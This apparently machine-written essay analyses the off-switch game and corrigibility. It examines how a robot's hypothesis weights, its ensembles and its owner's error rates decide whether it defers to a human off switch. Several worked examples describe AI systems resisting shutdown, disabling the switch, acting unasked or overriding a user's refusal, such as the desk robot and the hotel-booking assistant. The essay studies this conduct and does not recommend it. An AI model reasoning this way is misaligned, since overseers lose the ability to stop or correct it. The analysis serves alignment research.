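A robot that asks its owner a question still makes the final decision, but an off switch gives that decision to the owner, who can stop the robot. If the robot has a fixed goal of clearing desks, it has a reason to keep her away from the switch, because it can't clear any while it is off. A robot that is unsure what she wants has a reason to let her use the switch, because if she presses it, the action was probably a mistake. Except in one idealised case, the hypothesis weights determine whether that reason is strong enough for the robot to accept the switch.

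### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this choice as a game between a robot and a person. The robot has one action in mind, whose value to the person is $U$. She knows $U$ and the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without letting her intervene, which is worth $U$. Disabling the switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
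- It can propose the action and wait. She then either permits the action, which is worth $U$, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

By waiting, the robot defers to the person, who decides whether the action goes ahead. The robot's only aim is the best result for her. $U$ is a random draw from some distribution, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about $U$ is exactly that distribution. For the household robot, this assumption means that its hypothesis weights are correct.

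If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she permits an action worth $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. Suppose first that she is perfectly rational and permits the action exactly when it doesn't harm her. Let $G$ be the probability that the action is good times its average value when it is good, and let $L$ be the probability that it is bad times the average harm when it is bad. Waiting is then worth $G$, because she lets every good action through and stops every bad one. Acting at once is worth $G - L$, and switching off is worth 0. Subtracting the larger of these two from $G$ gives

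$$\Delta = \min(G, L).$$

In the main theorem of the off-switch game, the robot's incentive to wait is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

At the desk, $G = 9.5$ and $L = 1.5$ under the posterior weights, so the incentive to wait is 1.5. Under uniform weights, $G = 5$ and $L = 15$, so the incentive is 5. In both cases, it equals the value of an answer that reveals the whole truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to Good's.

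### Where an unweighted list is enough

With a perfectly rational owner and no penalty for waiting, the sizes of the weights don't affect the robot's choice. It waits whether the papers have a weight of one half or one in a million. The robot therefore chooses as well with two heads forced to disagree as it would with the exact posterior.

Ensembles forced to disagree also behave better than a small ensemble that samples the posterior faithfully. Two faithful draws would usually both favour clearing the desk, which makes $L$ zero and gives the robot no incentive to wait.

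If the owner is perfectly rational, we don't need to assume that the robot's belief is correct. She picks the better of $U$ and 0 whatever $U$ is, so no policy could do better than waiting for her. For someone who mainly wants the robot to accept an off switch, this is a good argument for covering the hypotheses and not worrying about their probabilities.

This argument requires the robot to see the human's decision as a response to $U$. If the robot thinks the switch goes off at random, regardless of $U$, then waiting yields only some fraction of $U$. However uncertain the robot is, that can't beat the better of acting and switching off.

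### An owner who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing the right thing, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Suppose the desk's owner decides wrongly with probability $e$, whichever hypothesis is true. Each mistake either forfeits a gain or lets a loss through, so mistakes reduce the value of waiting by $e(G+L)$ and

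$$\Delta = \min(G,L) - e\,(G+L).$$

The robot waits as long as $e$ is below $\min(G,L)/(G+L)$. Both $G$ and $L$ depend on the weights, so the weights now determine how many mistakes the robot will tolerate.

| Robot's belief | Weight on the papers | $G$ | $L$ | Waits while $e$ is below | Above that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior | 0.05 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 13.6% | Clears the desk unasked |
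| Two heads forced to disagree | 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 25% | Leaves the desk alone |
| Ten members, one objects | 0.1 | 9 | 3 | 25% | Clears the desk unasked |

If the posterior is right, the robot with two heads defers too much. At an error rate of 20%, it waits, which is worth 7.3 under the posterior, while clearing the desk at once would be worth 8. Many people would accept that loss because waiting ruins important papers in 1% of homes, compared with 5% for clearing at once. Above an error rate of 25%, the robot becomes useless and loses the full 8, but it never touches the desk without permission.

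An ensemble with many redundant members makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the right weight on the papers is 0.25, so that $G$ and $L$ are both 7.5 and deferring is better than clearing at once as long as the owner is wrong less than half the time. A ten-member ensemble with one objector stops deferring when the owner is wrong more than 25% of the time. If the owner is wrong 30% of the time, the robot calculates that clearing at once is worth 6 and waiting is worth 5.4, so it clears the desk without permission. Under the right weights, clearing is worth 0 and waiting is worth 3. By not waiting, the robot loses important papers in 25% of homes instead of 7.5%.

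Adding members who agree about the desk makes this worse. The robot tolerates an error rate of 13.6% with one objector among twenty members, but only 2.9% with one among a hundred. A diversity objective can therefore make a robot more or less willing to accept an off switch, depending on how many members disagree about the action.

A penalty for waiting has a similar effect, even if the owner never errs. If waiting reduces the payoff by $c$, the robot waits only when $\Delta$ is greater than $c$. With an error rate of 5%, the robot would give up at most 0.95 to wait under the posterior and at most 4 under uniform weights.

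### Which mistakes matter

Owners don't usually make both kinds of mistake equally often. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about $U$ and separate error rates for good and bad actions. The value of waiting is then

$$p^{+}(1-e_1)\,u^{+} + p^{-}e_2\,u^{-},$$

where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the probabilities that the action is good and bad, and $u^{+}$ and $u^{-}$ are its average values in those two cases. The owner refuses a good action with probability $e_1$ and permits a bad one with probability $e_2$.

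Five numbers therefore determine the robot's choice (the two probabilities sum to one). The robot needs the total weight on each side of the question and the average stakes there, but not a separate weight for every hypothesis. These are easier to estimate than a full posterior, but forced disagreement doesn't provide them, because counting ensemble members on each side gives the wrong total weights.

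The formula also shows that different weights make the robot sensitive to different mistakes. An overcautious owner never permits a bad action but sometimes refuses a good one. The robot with the posterior waits for her only if she refuses fewer than 15.8% of good proposals, because it would clear the desk if it didn't wait, and her refusals can block that when it would be good. The robot with uniform weights waits however often she refuses, because it would do nothing if it didn't wait.

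The results reverse for a careless owner who permits every good action and some bad ones. The robot with the posterior waits unless she approves everything, because even occasional objections make waiting better than clearing the desk without asking. The robot with uniform weights stops waiting once she permits more than a third of the bad actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same model of choice as for the CoinRun demonstrator, in which people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high. Under this model, the robot with the posterior waits for the owner as long as she wrongly refuses less than about 16% of good clearings. For the robot with uniform weights, the limit is about 39%.

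### Spread, bias and the price of doubt

For a belief about $U$ in the shape of a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more likely the person is to permit an action when it becomes slightly more valuable. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, by stopping an action it expected to be good or permitting one it expected to be bad.

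The proof uses the definition of $\Delta$ and one identity. For a normally distributed $U$ and a smooth function $f$, the average of $U f(U)$ equals $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(U)]$. Setting $f = \pi$ and subtracting the larger of $\mu$ and 0 gives the result.

The subtracted term, $|\mu|\Pr(C)$, is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. The other term is what it gains because her decisions follow the value of the action. Deference therefore becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows and less attractive as its best guess moves away from zero.

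Hypothesis weights affect both. At the desk, the posterior gives a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 8.7, while uniform weights give a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 20. (The formula doesn't apply directly to a belief with only two possible values, but the weights have the same two effects.)

One could therefore make a robot easier to switch off by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this in a simulation. A designer builds a robot for customers whose values of $U$ follow a bell curve, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of her value. The designer can set how uncertain the robot remains afterwards. The robot's incentive to wait rises with its uncertainty, but the average value to customers peaks when the spread of its belief equals that of the true Bayesian posterior. Any further doubt makes the robot less useful,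 and the loss is steeper when the robot can choose among more actions.

They conclude that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. This is the most direct support in the off-switch literature for keeping posterior weights. But the simulation assumes that the designer knows how customers' values are distributed, and it measures average value. A designer who cares more about rare disasters than about average value might still choose a robot with too much doubt. A diversity objective is a poor way to add that doubt, because the ten-member ensemble ends up with too little doubt.

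### After a user selects one head

The defence of DivDis in the earlier examples was that the user selects one head, so the weights of the others no longer matter. For an off switch, selecting one head is itself a problem, because a robot that keeps only the head in favour of clearing has no doubt left about the owner's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with all its belief on one reward function has a reason to avoid waiting unless the person is perfectly rational. With $G = 10$ and $L = 0$, the incentive to wait is $-10e$, which is negative even if the owner errs only once in a million decisions.

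If the user selected the right head, the robot does little harm when it acts without asking. But it reasons the same way when a few unrepresentative labels led to the wrong head, which is when the owner needs the off switch.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach the same conclusion with robots that learn. In their model, a person first sends the robot her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these to estimate how much she values each option, then decides whether to introduce a new option, keep the existing one or let her choose. If she sometimes errs, a robot with no uncertainty never lets her choose. If sending messages also takes effort, such a robot doesn't let her choose even when she is perfectly rational.

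Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each. One robot kept only the most probable estimate of the person's values, which they liken to training an ordinary neural network, and it never deferred. Three others used different approximations to the posterior, from a crude one to a more exact one that requires sampling. All three sometimes deferred, and they made fairly similar decisions.

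This is encouraging for anyone who can only get approximate weights. It is less encouraging for anyone whose weights are badly wrong, because all three approximations started from the same prior. In the model, that prior is common knowledge, an assumption Benavoli and colleagues call unlikely to hold in practice.

An engineer could avoid the problem by keeping the rejected heads for the decision about whether to wait. HyRe, for example, keeps every head and only lowers the weights of those that make mistakes. If two heads start with equal weights, then after three labels in favour of clearing, the robot will wait for an owner who errs up to 13% of the time. The limit falls to 2% after five labels and 0.014% after ten.

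The decline is more abrupt under HyRe's own assumption that the right head disagrees with 27% of labels. If the robot also expects the owner to misuse the switch 27% of the time, it waits for permission after two labels in favour of clearing but acts without it after three.

### A robot that hears "no" and carries on

An assistant that is unsure what a person wants may still do better by acting without asking if the person can be wrong. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows this with an assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and waiting for Alice's answer is worth 40.5 if she is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without permission.

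A noisy microphone could cause a misleading answer, but Neth's more important examples are people who lie about what they want or deceive themselves. Those problems are harder to fix. An engineer could make Rob ignore the possibility that people do this, but then Rob would have a bad model of people, which would make it worse at many other tasks.

Rob still values information. At an error rate of 2%, letting Alice decide is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem guarantees that hearing a free answer doesn't hurt, but not that Rob should obey it.

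The household robot behaves the same way. Suppose its owner errs 20% of the time. If she says no, the weight on the papers rises from 0.05 to 0.17. That is still below the 0.25 at which the robot would stop, so it clears the desk against her instructions. With uniform weights, the same refusal raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.8, and the robot obeys.

Once answers can mislead, whether the robot obeys depends on its prior. Neth accepts that a robot with good reasons to distrust an answer ought to ignore it, provided its prior is reasonable. But the point of making robots uncertain was to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, and writing down the correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. Leaving the list unweighted doesn't avoid the problem, because uniform weights are also a prior.

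Neth also gives reasons why a robot might not want the information. Good's theorem applies only to an agent that is certain that it will update correctly, but exact updating is computationally intractable in general. A realistic agent should therefore assign some probability to updating incorrectly, which can make it rational to turn down free information. Agents that give extra importance to bad outcomes can also prefer not to know, because the risk of misleading evidence matters more to them.

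The same is true of some agents with imprecise beliefs, which use a range of probabilities instead of one. An unweighted list is the extreme case, which allows every assignment of weights. Under the worst-case rule, the household robot would leave the desk alone rather than wait for an owner who ever makes a mistake, because waiting, unlike doing nothing, could then lead to ruined papers. Under minimax regret, it would wait for her as long as she erred less than a third of the time. Neither robot clears the desk unasked, so an unweighted list doesn't necessarily make a robot resist the switch. But the worst-case robot is useless in practice, because every real owner makes mistakes.

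### Missing hypotheses

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines robots that, unlike those discussed so far, don't have the right hypothesis on their list. A person who knows her own preferences gives a series of orders, and the robot estimates her preferences from them and decides whether to obey. If the robot's model leaves out features that matter to her, it obeys less than it should. If the model contains extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeys more, and it still achieves more than a robot that obeys blindly. The paper suggests giving the robot a more complex model than it needs, so that it errs on the side of obedience.

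That favours a broad list of features, since each extra feature gives the robot another way it could be wrong about the owner. It doesn't favour a large number of heads. The ten-member ensemble became less obedient as it grew, and an extra head that agrees about the desk only adds a vote for clearing it.

The paper also finds that a robot obeys her first order most readily if it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of preferences that makes her orders most probable. This estimate doesn't use a prior, so nothing outweighs a single order. Starting with equal weights on two opposed heads has a similar effect, as the refusal at the desk showed.

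Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is more pessimistic. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. Carey constructs cases in which programmers' errors in the set of possible reward functions remove the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In the desk example, if no hypothesis on the list allows the papers to matter, then $L = 0$ and the robot regards every attempt to stop it as a mistake, however the hypotheses are weighted.

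### When the robot knows things the owner doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption and finds that an AI may do better by bypassing even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The code is written for either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant can see which version the code is for, and the user can see which version she runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

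| Value of running the code | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to permit the code if she is on version 2.0 and refuse it if she is on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. They average 1.75 if the assistant instead runs code for version 1.0 without permission and waits only when it has code for version 2.0. The user can then tell which code the assistant has by whether it waits, so she can avoid the −5 without losing the +3.

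The assistant here doesn't defer even though its probabilities are exactly right, but wrong weights can make the outcome worse. If only 10% of users run version 1.0 and the assistant assumes half do, running the older code without asking loses 0.6 on average, and the assistant would have done better to switch itself off.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the user already knows. Otherwise, giving the user more information doesn't reliably make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the user sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the full number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking under the best joint policy. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33, but she loses her veto over that code. Garber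 and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### A robot with nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act. Critics have developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) describes the objection as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research agenda of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

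Suppose the household robot could find out for certain whether the papers matter by watching the owner for a day, and the delay reduces the payoff by 1. With the posterior weights, watching and then acting is worth 8.5, while letting her decide is worth 8.4 if she errs 10% of the time. With uniform weights, watching and then acting is worth 4, and letting her decide is worth 3. With either set of weights, the robot would rather keep her from the switch until it has finished watching, and then act without permission.

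After that, her decisions give the robot no new information about what she wants. A capable robot would also foresee this and could have a reason to avoid the switch from the start.

Designers could try to keep the robot uncertain by making it believe that her behaviour reveals nothing about her goals. But then her pressing the switch would reveal nothing either, so the robot would have no reason to respect it. If no observation can resolve some of the robot's uncertainty, it acts on the average reward function and behaves as if it had a single fixed goal. Two hypotheses that fit all possible evidence equally well would leave it in this position. Their weights determine whether it clears desks or leaves them alone, but don't give it a reason to accept the switch.

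Researchers who favour the CHAI approach reply that a robot that has truly learned what people want should sometimes disobey, just as good parents don't carry out a wish their toddler makes in a fit of anger. On this view, the danger is a robot that finishes learning with the wrong answer because the true reward function was missing from its list or started with too little weight. The critics agree, but think nobody knows how to write a prior that reliably leads to the right answer. They therefore want an off switch that still works when the prior is wrong, which a robot that trusts its own updated beliefs won't provide.

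Freedman and Gleave give a more moderate reply in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022). ("Corrigible" describes a system that lets people correct it or turn it off.) They show that deference can break down if the game repeats, the person errs or her feedback carries a penalty, but they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. A robot that sometimes ignores the switch may still respect it when the result would otherwise be catastrophic. The desk example partly supports this. Suppose the papers matter with probability 0.05, and clearing them away would then be worth −300. The robot waits for an owner who errs less than 39% of the time and otherwise leaves the desk alone. But this protection disappears if the robot learns to give the possibility that the papers matter a weight of 0.001 instead of the correct 0.05. It would then clear the desk unasked if the owner errs more than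 about 3% of the time.

Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, and would rather not rely on the robot's beliefs at all. For example, engineers might only have to implement and verify one small module correctly, instead of an entire prior and set of reward functions. Carey also finds problems with the simple ways of adding such a guarantee to a robot that learns what people value.

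## Whether trustworthy weights can be obtained

In most of the desk examples where the posterior did better than uniform weights, it was assumed to be correct. A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that anyone could obtain such weights for a real robot.

The weights don't have to be perfect to do better than uniform weights of $1/K$. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.05 to the hypothesis that the papers matter, and let $p$ be the share of homes where it assigns this weight and the papers really do matter, out of all homes where it assigns this weight. The robot clears the desk, which is worth $10 - 40p$ on average. How large $p$ can be before uniform weights do better depends on the robot's other options.

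| Situation | Robot with uniform weights | A weight of 0.05 does better if $p$ is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody to ask | Leaves the desk: 0 | 25% |
| Asking has a cost of 2 | Asks: $8 - 10p$ | 6.7% |
| Owner has an off switch and errs 20% of the time | Waits: $8 - 14p$ | 7.7% |

A robot on its own can still gain from using its weights when they are wrong by a factor of almost five. If it could have asked or waited, even a small error in them can remove that gain.

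### Priors chosen for convenience

When the data can't separate two hypotheses, their weights are only as trustworthy as the prior. The default prior for a neural network is an independent normal distribution centered at zero for each parameter. It is easy to compute with, but nobody derived it from what people want.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* how averaging over the posterior can harm predictions when the inputs change after training. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. A parameter that multiplies such a pixel has no effect on the training predictions, so its posterior is identical to its prior, and every network drawn from the posterior has a random value for it. If noise later makes the corner pixels nonzero, those random values affect the predictions.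 Ordinary training looks for the single most probable value of each such parameter, which is zero, and so ignores the corners. The same problem arises with any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in training.

Averaging over the posterior was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single trained network on ordinary test photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions it got 44% right, compared with 69% for the single network. The averaged networks were sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a crude approximation of the posterior probably didn't cause the poor result.

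Reward models have the same weakness. One design in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes each answer by a list of features $z$ and computes its reward as a weighted sum of them. If each parameter has prior variance $1/\lambda$, the variance of the reward is

$$u(z)^2 = z^\top H^{-1} z, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I,$$

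where the sum runs over training comparisons between a preferred answer $z^+$ and a rejected one $z^-$. If no comparison varied a feature, the sum adds nothing in that direction, and the variance there is still $1/\lambda$. A robot that has never seen a choice between ruined papers and intact ones would be exactly as uncertain about them as the engineer's choice of $\lambda$ made it.

A posterior can also concentrate on the wrong goal, because ambiguous data favour whichever hypothesis the most parameter settings implement. If that hypothesis is "go by the background", more photographs of cows on grass increase its weight. Steger and colleagues note that features correlated with the labels may also prevent ordinary training from reaching other peaks of the posterior.

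Izmailov and colleagues also compared posterior and uniform weights in a small experiment on an ambiguous task. They altered ten pixels in the training digits so that these pixels were enough to reveal the label, then tested on digits without this clue. The ensemble gave equal weight to ten independently trained networks. Log-likelihood measures how good the predicted probabilities are, and higher is better.

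| | Fully connected: accuracy | Log-likelihood | Convolutional: accuracy | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 88.7% | −0.53 | 48.6% | −2.21 |
| Ensemble, equal weights | 88.7% | −0.53 | 73.0% | −1.04 |
| Posterior average | 90.8% | −0.60 | 64.3% | −1.33 |

The ensemble clearly outperformed the posterior average with the convolutional network, a type designed for images. With the fully connected network, the posterior average was more accurate, but its probabilities were worse. The ensemble's training included no term that encouraged its members to disagree, and nobody measured how much weight each method gave to the hypothesis "read the digit", so these results compare the whole methods, not just their weights.

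### A wrong model of the owner

The likelihood can also be misleading. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any commonly used model of it.

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. An observer wants to infer how much she values finishing it. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. If the observer assumes that she chooses rationally, apart from random noise, each idle day is evidence that she doesn't care. After six days, the observer is very confident of this. When she does the work on the ninth day, the estimate returns to about where it began, because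 the observer now attributes the whole sequence to noise. An observer who allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

The desk example shows how fast such false confidence can grow. Suppose the papers matter, but the owner puts off sorting them and touches them only one day in ten. The robot assumes that an owner leaves the pile alone on 90% of days if the papers don't matter and on 60% if they do. Each untouched day then multiplies the odds that the papers don't matter by 1.5, and each day of sorting divides them by 4. If the odds start even, they reach 9.6 to 1 after ten typical days, about 890 to 1 after thirty and almost seven billion to 1 after a hundred. More data of this kind can't correct the robot because the owner behaves exactly as the wrong hypothesis predicts, so the robot would have done better to keep its uniform weights.

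A model can predict well and still be wrong about what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the task serves the goal would make it less accurate than the first model. They concede that the details of how the person works might favour the right model, but point out that researchers expected language models based on grammar to beat simpler ones that ignored it, and the simpler ones predicted better.

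### What behaviour can't reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would not reveal their reward function. The paper describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$, and for any reward function, some planner would produce it. For example, an owner who never lets anyone touch her papers might value them and act sensibly, or she might want them destroyed and always do the opposite of what she wants.

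Armstrong and Mindermann find that giving simpler explanations more weight, the obvious Bayesian answer, doesn't help. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. A program for $(p, R)$ needs only a short addition to produce $(-p, -R)$, in which the reward and the planner's response to it are both reversed, so the right reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are also close to the minimum length, such as one in which a person has no preferences and her planner is just a list of everything she does. They argue, without a proof, that the right explanation is longer than these because it has to specify how strong each human bias is.

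Hypotheses that are "about equally simple" can still have unequal weights. If each extra bit of program length halves the weight, a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the difference depends on the choice of programming language and could favour either hypothesis.

None of this is a reason to prefer an unweighted list. A list of everything compatible with the owner's behaviour would contain both the right reward function and its opposite, and uniform weights would treat them as equally likely. Any usable list already excludes the possibility that the owner always does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such exclusions normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about each other's motives.

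### Repairs

A Bayesian who doubts a likelihood can temper it by raising it to a power below one, so that the data count for less. With a power of 0.1, the robot that watches the procrastinating owner takes 100 days to reach the odds it would otherwise reach in ten, but the odds still move the wrong way. Izmailov and colleagues tested the opposite change, a "cold" posterior, sharpened by raising it to the power of 100. On the digits, it helped with some kinds of noise and did harm with other distortions, with no significant improvement on average.

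Another response is to design a better prior. Izmailov and colleagues designed one that keeps parameters close to zero in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With it, the posterior average was competitive with ordinary ensembles on many distorted images. The new prior did not help with the ten revealing pixels. Accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.4% with the convolutional network, and fell from 90.8% to 87.0% with the fully connected one. Those pixels vary a lot in training, so the new prior encourages the network to use them.

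A prior over a short list of goals is easier to defend than one over parameters. If a survey shows that the papers matter to 5% of owners with desks like this one, the robot can start from that figure. This works only for goals that someone thought to put in the survey.

Held-out human judgments can then show whether the weights are calibrated. In the table at the start of this section, the robot that could ask needed $p$ to be below 6.7%. To distinguish a true share of 5% from 6.7% by two standard errors takes a random sample of about 700 owners. That is too many for one household but feasible for a manufacturer, which can use the result for every robot it sells. (The same judgments could instead go into reweighting the hypotheses, as in HyRe, but then they would no longer be an independent check.)

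Such a check requires judges who know the right answer when the hypotheses differ. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather for developers who can see temperature and rainfall measurements but not whether the sun was shining. One system might report what it believes, and another might report whatever the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' feedback is always correct in training, both systems earn full marks. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest system. The proof doesn't show that the dishonest system is likely, and held-out judgments of the same kind can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

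### What forced disagreement does to ordinary accuracy

The sceptic's objections to posterior weights would matter less to a user if a disagreement objective were harmless. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), is the largest study of whether it is. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks each on four image data sets, using four training terms to encourage disagreement to varying degrees or to discourage it.

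Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% with moderate encouragement and 70.2% with strong encouragement. Discouraging disagreement left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles as good as before or better. Calibration and accuracy on a new set of test images followed a similar pattern.

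Abe and colleagues explain this by splitting the ensemble's loss into the average loss of its members minus a measure of their diversity. Diversity helps only if it increases by more than the average loss does. Large networks are usually confident and right, which leaves little to gain. If four networks each give the correct label a probability of 0.99 and training lowers one network's probability to 0.5, the ensemble's probability falls to 0.87. In their tests, an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which the members came to disagree.

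The study did not test ambiguous goals. Its training labels had a single intended meaning, and the added terms acted on the training images, not on unlabelled target data as in DivDis. It also always averaged the members equally instead of picking one. The study provides strong evidence against forcing members to disagree where the data determine the answer, but little evidence about cases where the data support more than one answer. Even on unambiguous tasks, large ensembles could benefit from disagreement when they predicted an unbounded number rather than a class. Reward models fall between these two types of task, since they produce unbounded scores but learn them by classifying which answer is better.

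### How well calibrated reward models are

*RewardUQ* compares three kinds of ensemble with the Bayesian design described above. It trains them on up to 273,000 human or AI preferences and tests them on RewardBench. The Bayesian design scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads scored higher on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method, and networks already trained as reward models gave better results.

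The methods were about equally well calibrated, with an average gap of less than 0.1 between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The selection procedure may have contributed to this, since it favoured settings whose calibration error on validation data was under 0.05. A gap of 0.1 is also large for the desk example, because a stated 5% could really be 15%, more than twice the limit for a robot that could have asked. *RewardUQ* did not test what happens when a system acts on these estimates.

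Part of the error comes from training. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the usual loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. It recommends losses that keep the difference, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome.

Qiao and colleagues give some support for learning the weights from held-out data. They trained their heads on 80% of the data and used the other 20% to learn how to weight them. Their Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.167 for a competing method. Three standard ways of correcting a single model's probabilities, fitted to the same 20%, did worse than either on most measures. So varying the weights from one input to the next worked better than rescaling one model's output, though the held-out labels came from a language model's success rates rather than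 from people.

A reward model can lose its calibration once a system starts to optimise against it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the system's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data, so even unlimited data of the original kind may not produce the best policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a more encouraging case, in which a reward calibrated on answers from four language models was kept fixed while a fifth, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on it for 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the model did not learn to inflate it. But the run was short, and every question had a known correct answer.

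### A test that would separate the two sides

These studies measure the calibration of predictions, not of hypothesis weights. To check the weights, the experimenter must know the true reward. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) provide a partial template in *The Alignment Auditor*. They train a language model with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, then infer the reward from the model's answers, using an explicit prior and several rounds of updating. To test for false confidence, they insert irrelevant keywords and see whether the uncertainty rises. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the original model on the inferred reward and compare it with one trained on the true reward.

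Their posterior is a single bell curve, so it can't represent two separate goals, and the final step uses only its mean. They also treat a shrinking posterior as a sign of progress. In the example of the procrastinating woman, the wrong model would have passed that check for days and failed it only when she did the work.

A fuller test could use a simulated household and a short list of reward functions. The experimenter would draw each owner's true reward from known proportions, such as 95% and 5%, so that the correct weights are known too. Three things should then vary independently:

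- the share of training situations that distinguish the goals, from none to about 10%
- whether the more common goal is also the one that networks learn more easily, since otherwise a bias towards simple goals could pass for good calibration
- whether the owners behave as the likelihood assumes or, for instance, procrastinate

Every method should get the same list of hypotheses, because otherwise better coverage could look like better weights. The comparison would include uniform weights, posterior weights, and each of those updated on one, three or ten labels, with the true proportions as the upper limit. Another condition could add redundant members that agree about the desk, to see how much they distort each method's choices.

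The experimenter should record regret when the robot acts alone, the number of questions it asks, the net value after subtracting the penalty for asking, and how often it waits for owners with different error rates, rather than accuracy. At the desk, with the true share at 5%, acting alone on the correct weights gives an average regret of 1.5, compared with 9.5 for uniform weights. If posterior weights kept most of that advantage with procrastinating owners and hard-to-learn goals, the sceptic's main objections would fail. If they lost it there, $1/K$ would be the safer starting point. If three labels were enough to close the gap, the choice of starting weights would matter only for a robot's first few decisions.

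Small weights attached to severe harms are the hardest to verify. If the papers are irreplaceable in one home in a thousand, a sample of 700 homes has about an even chance of containing no such home.
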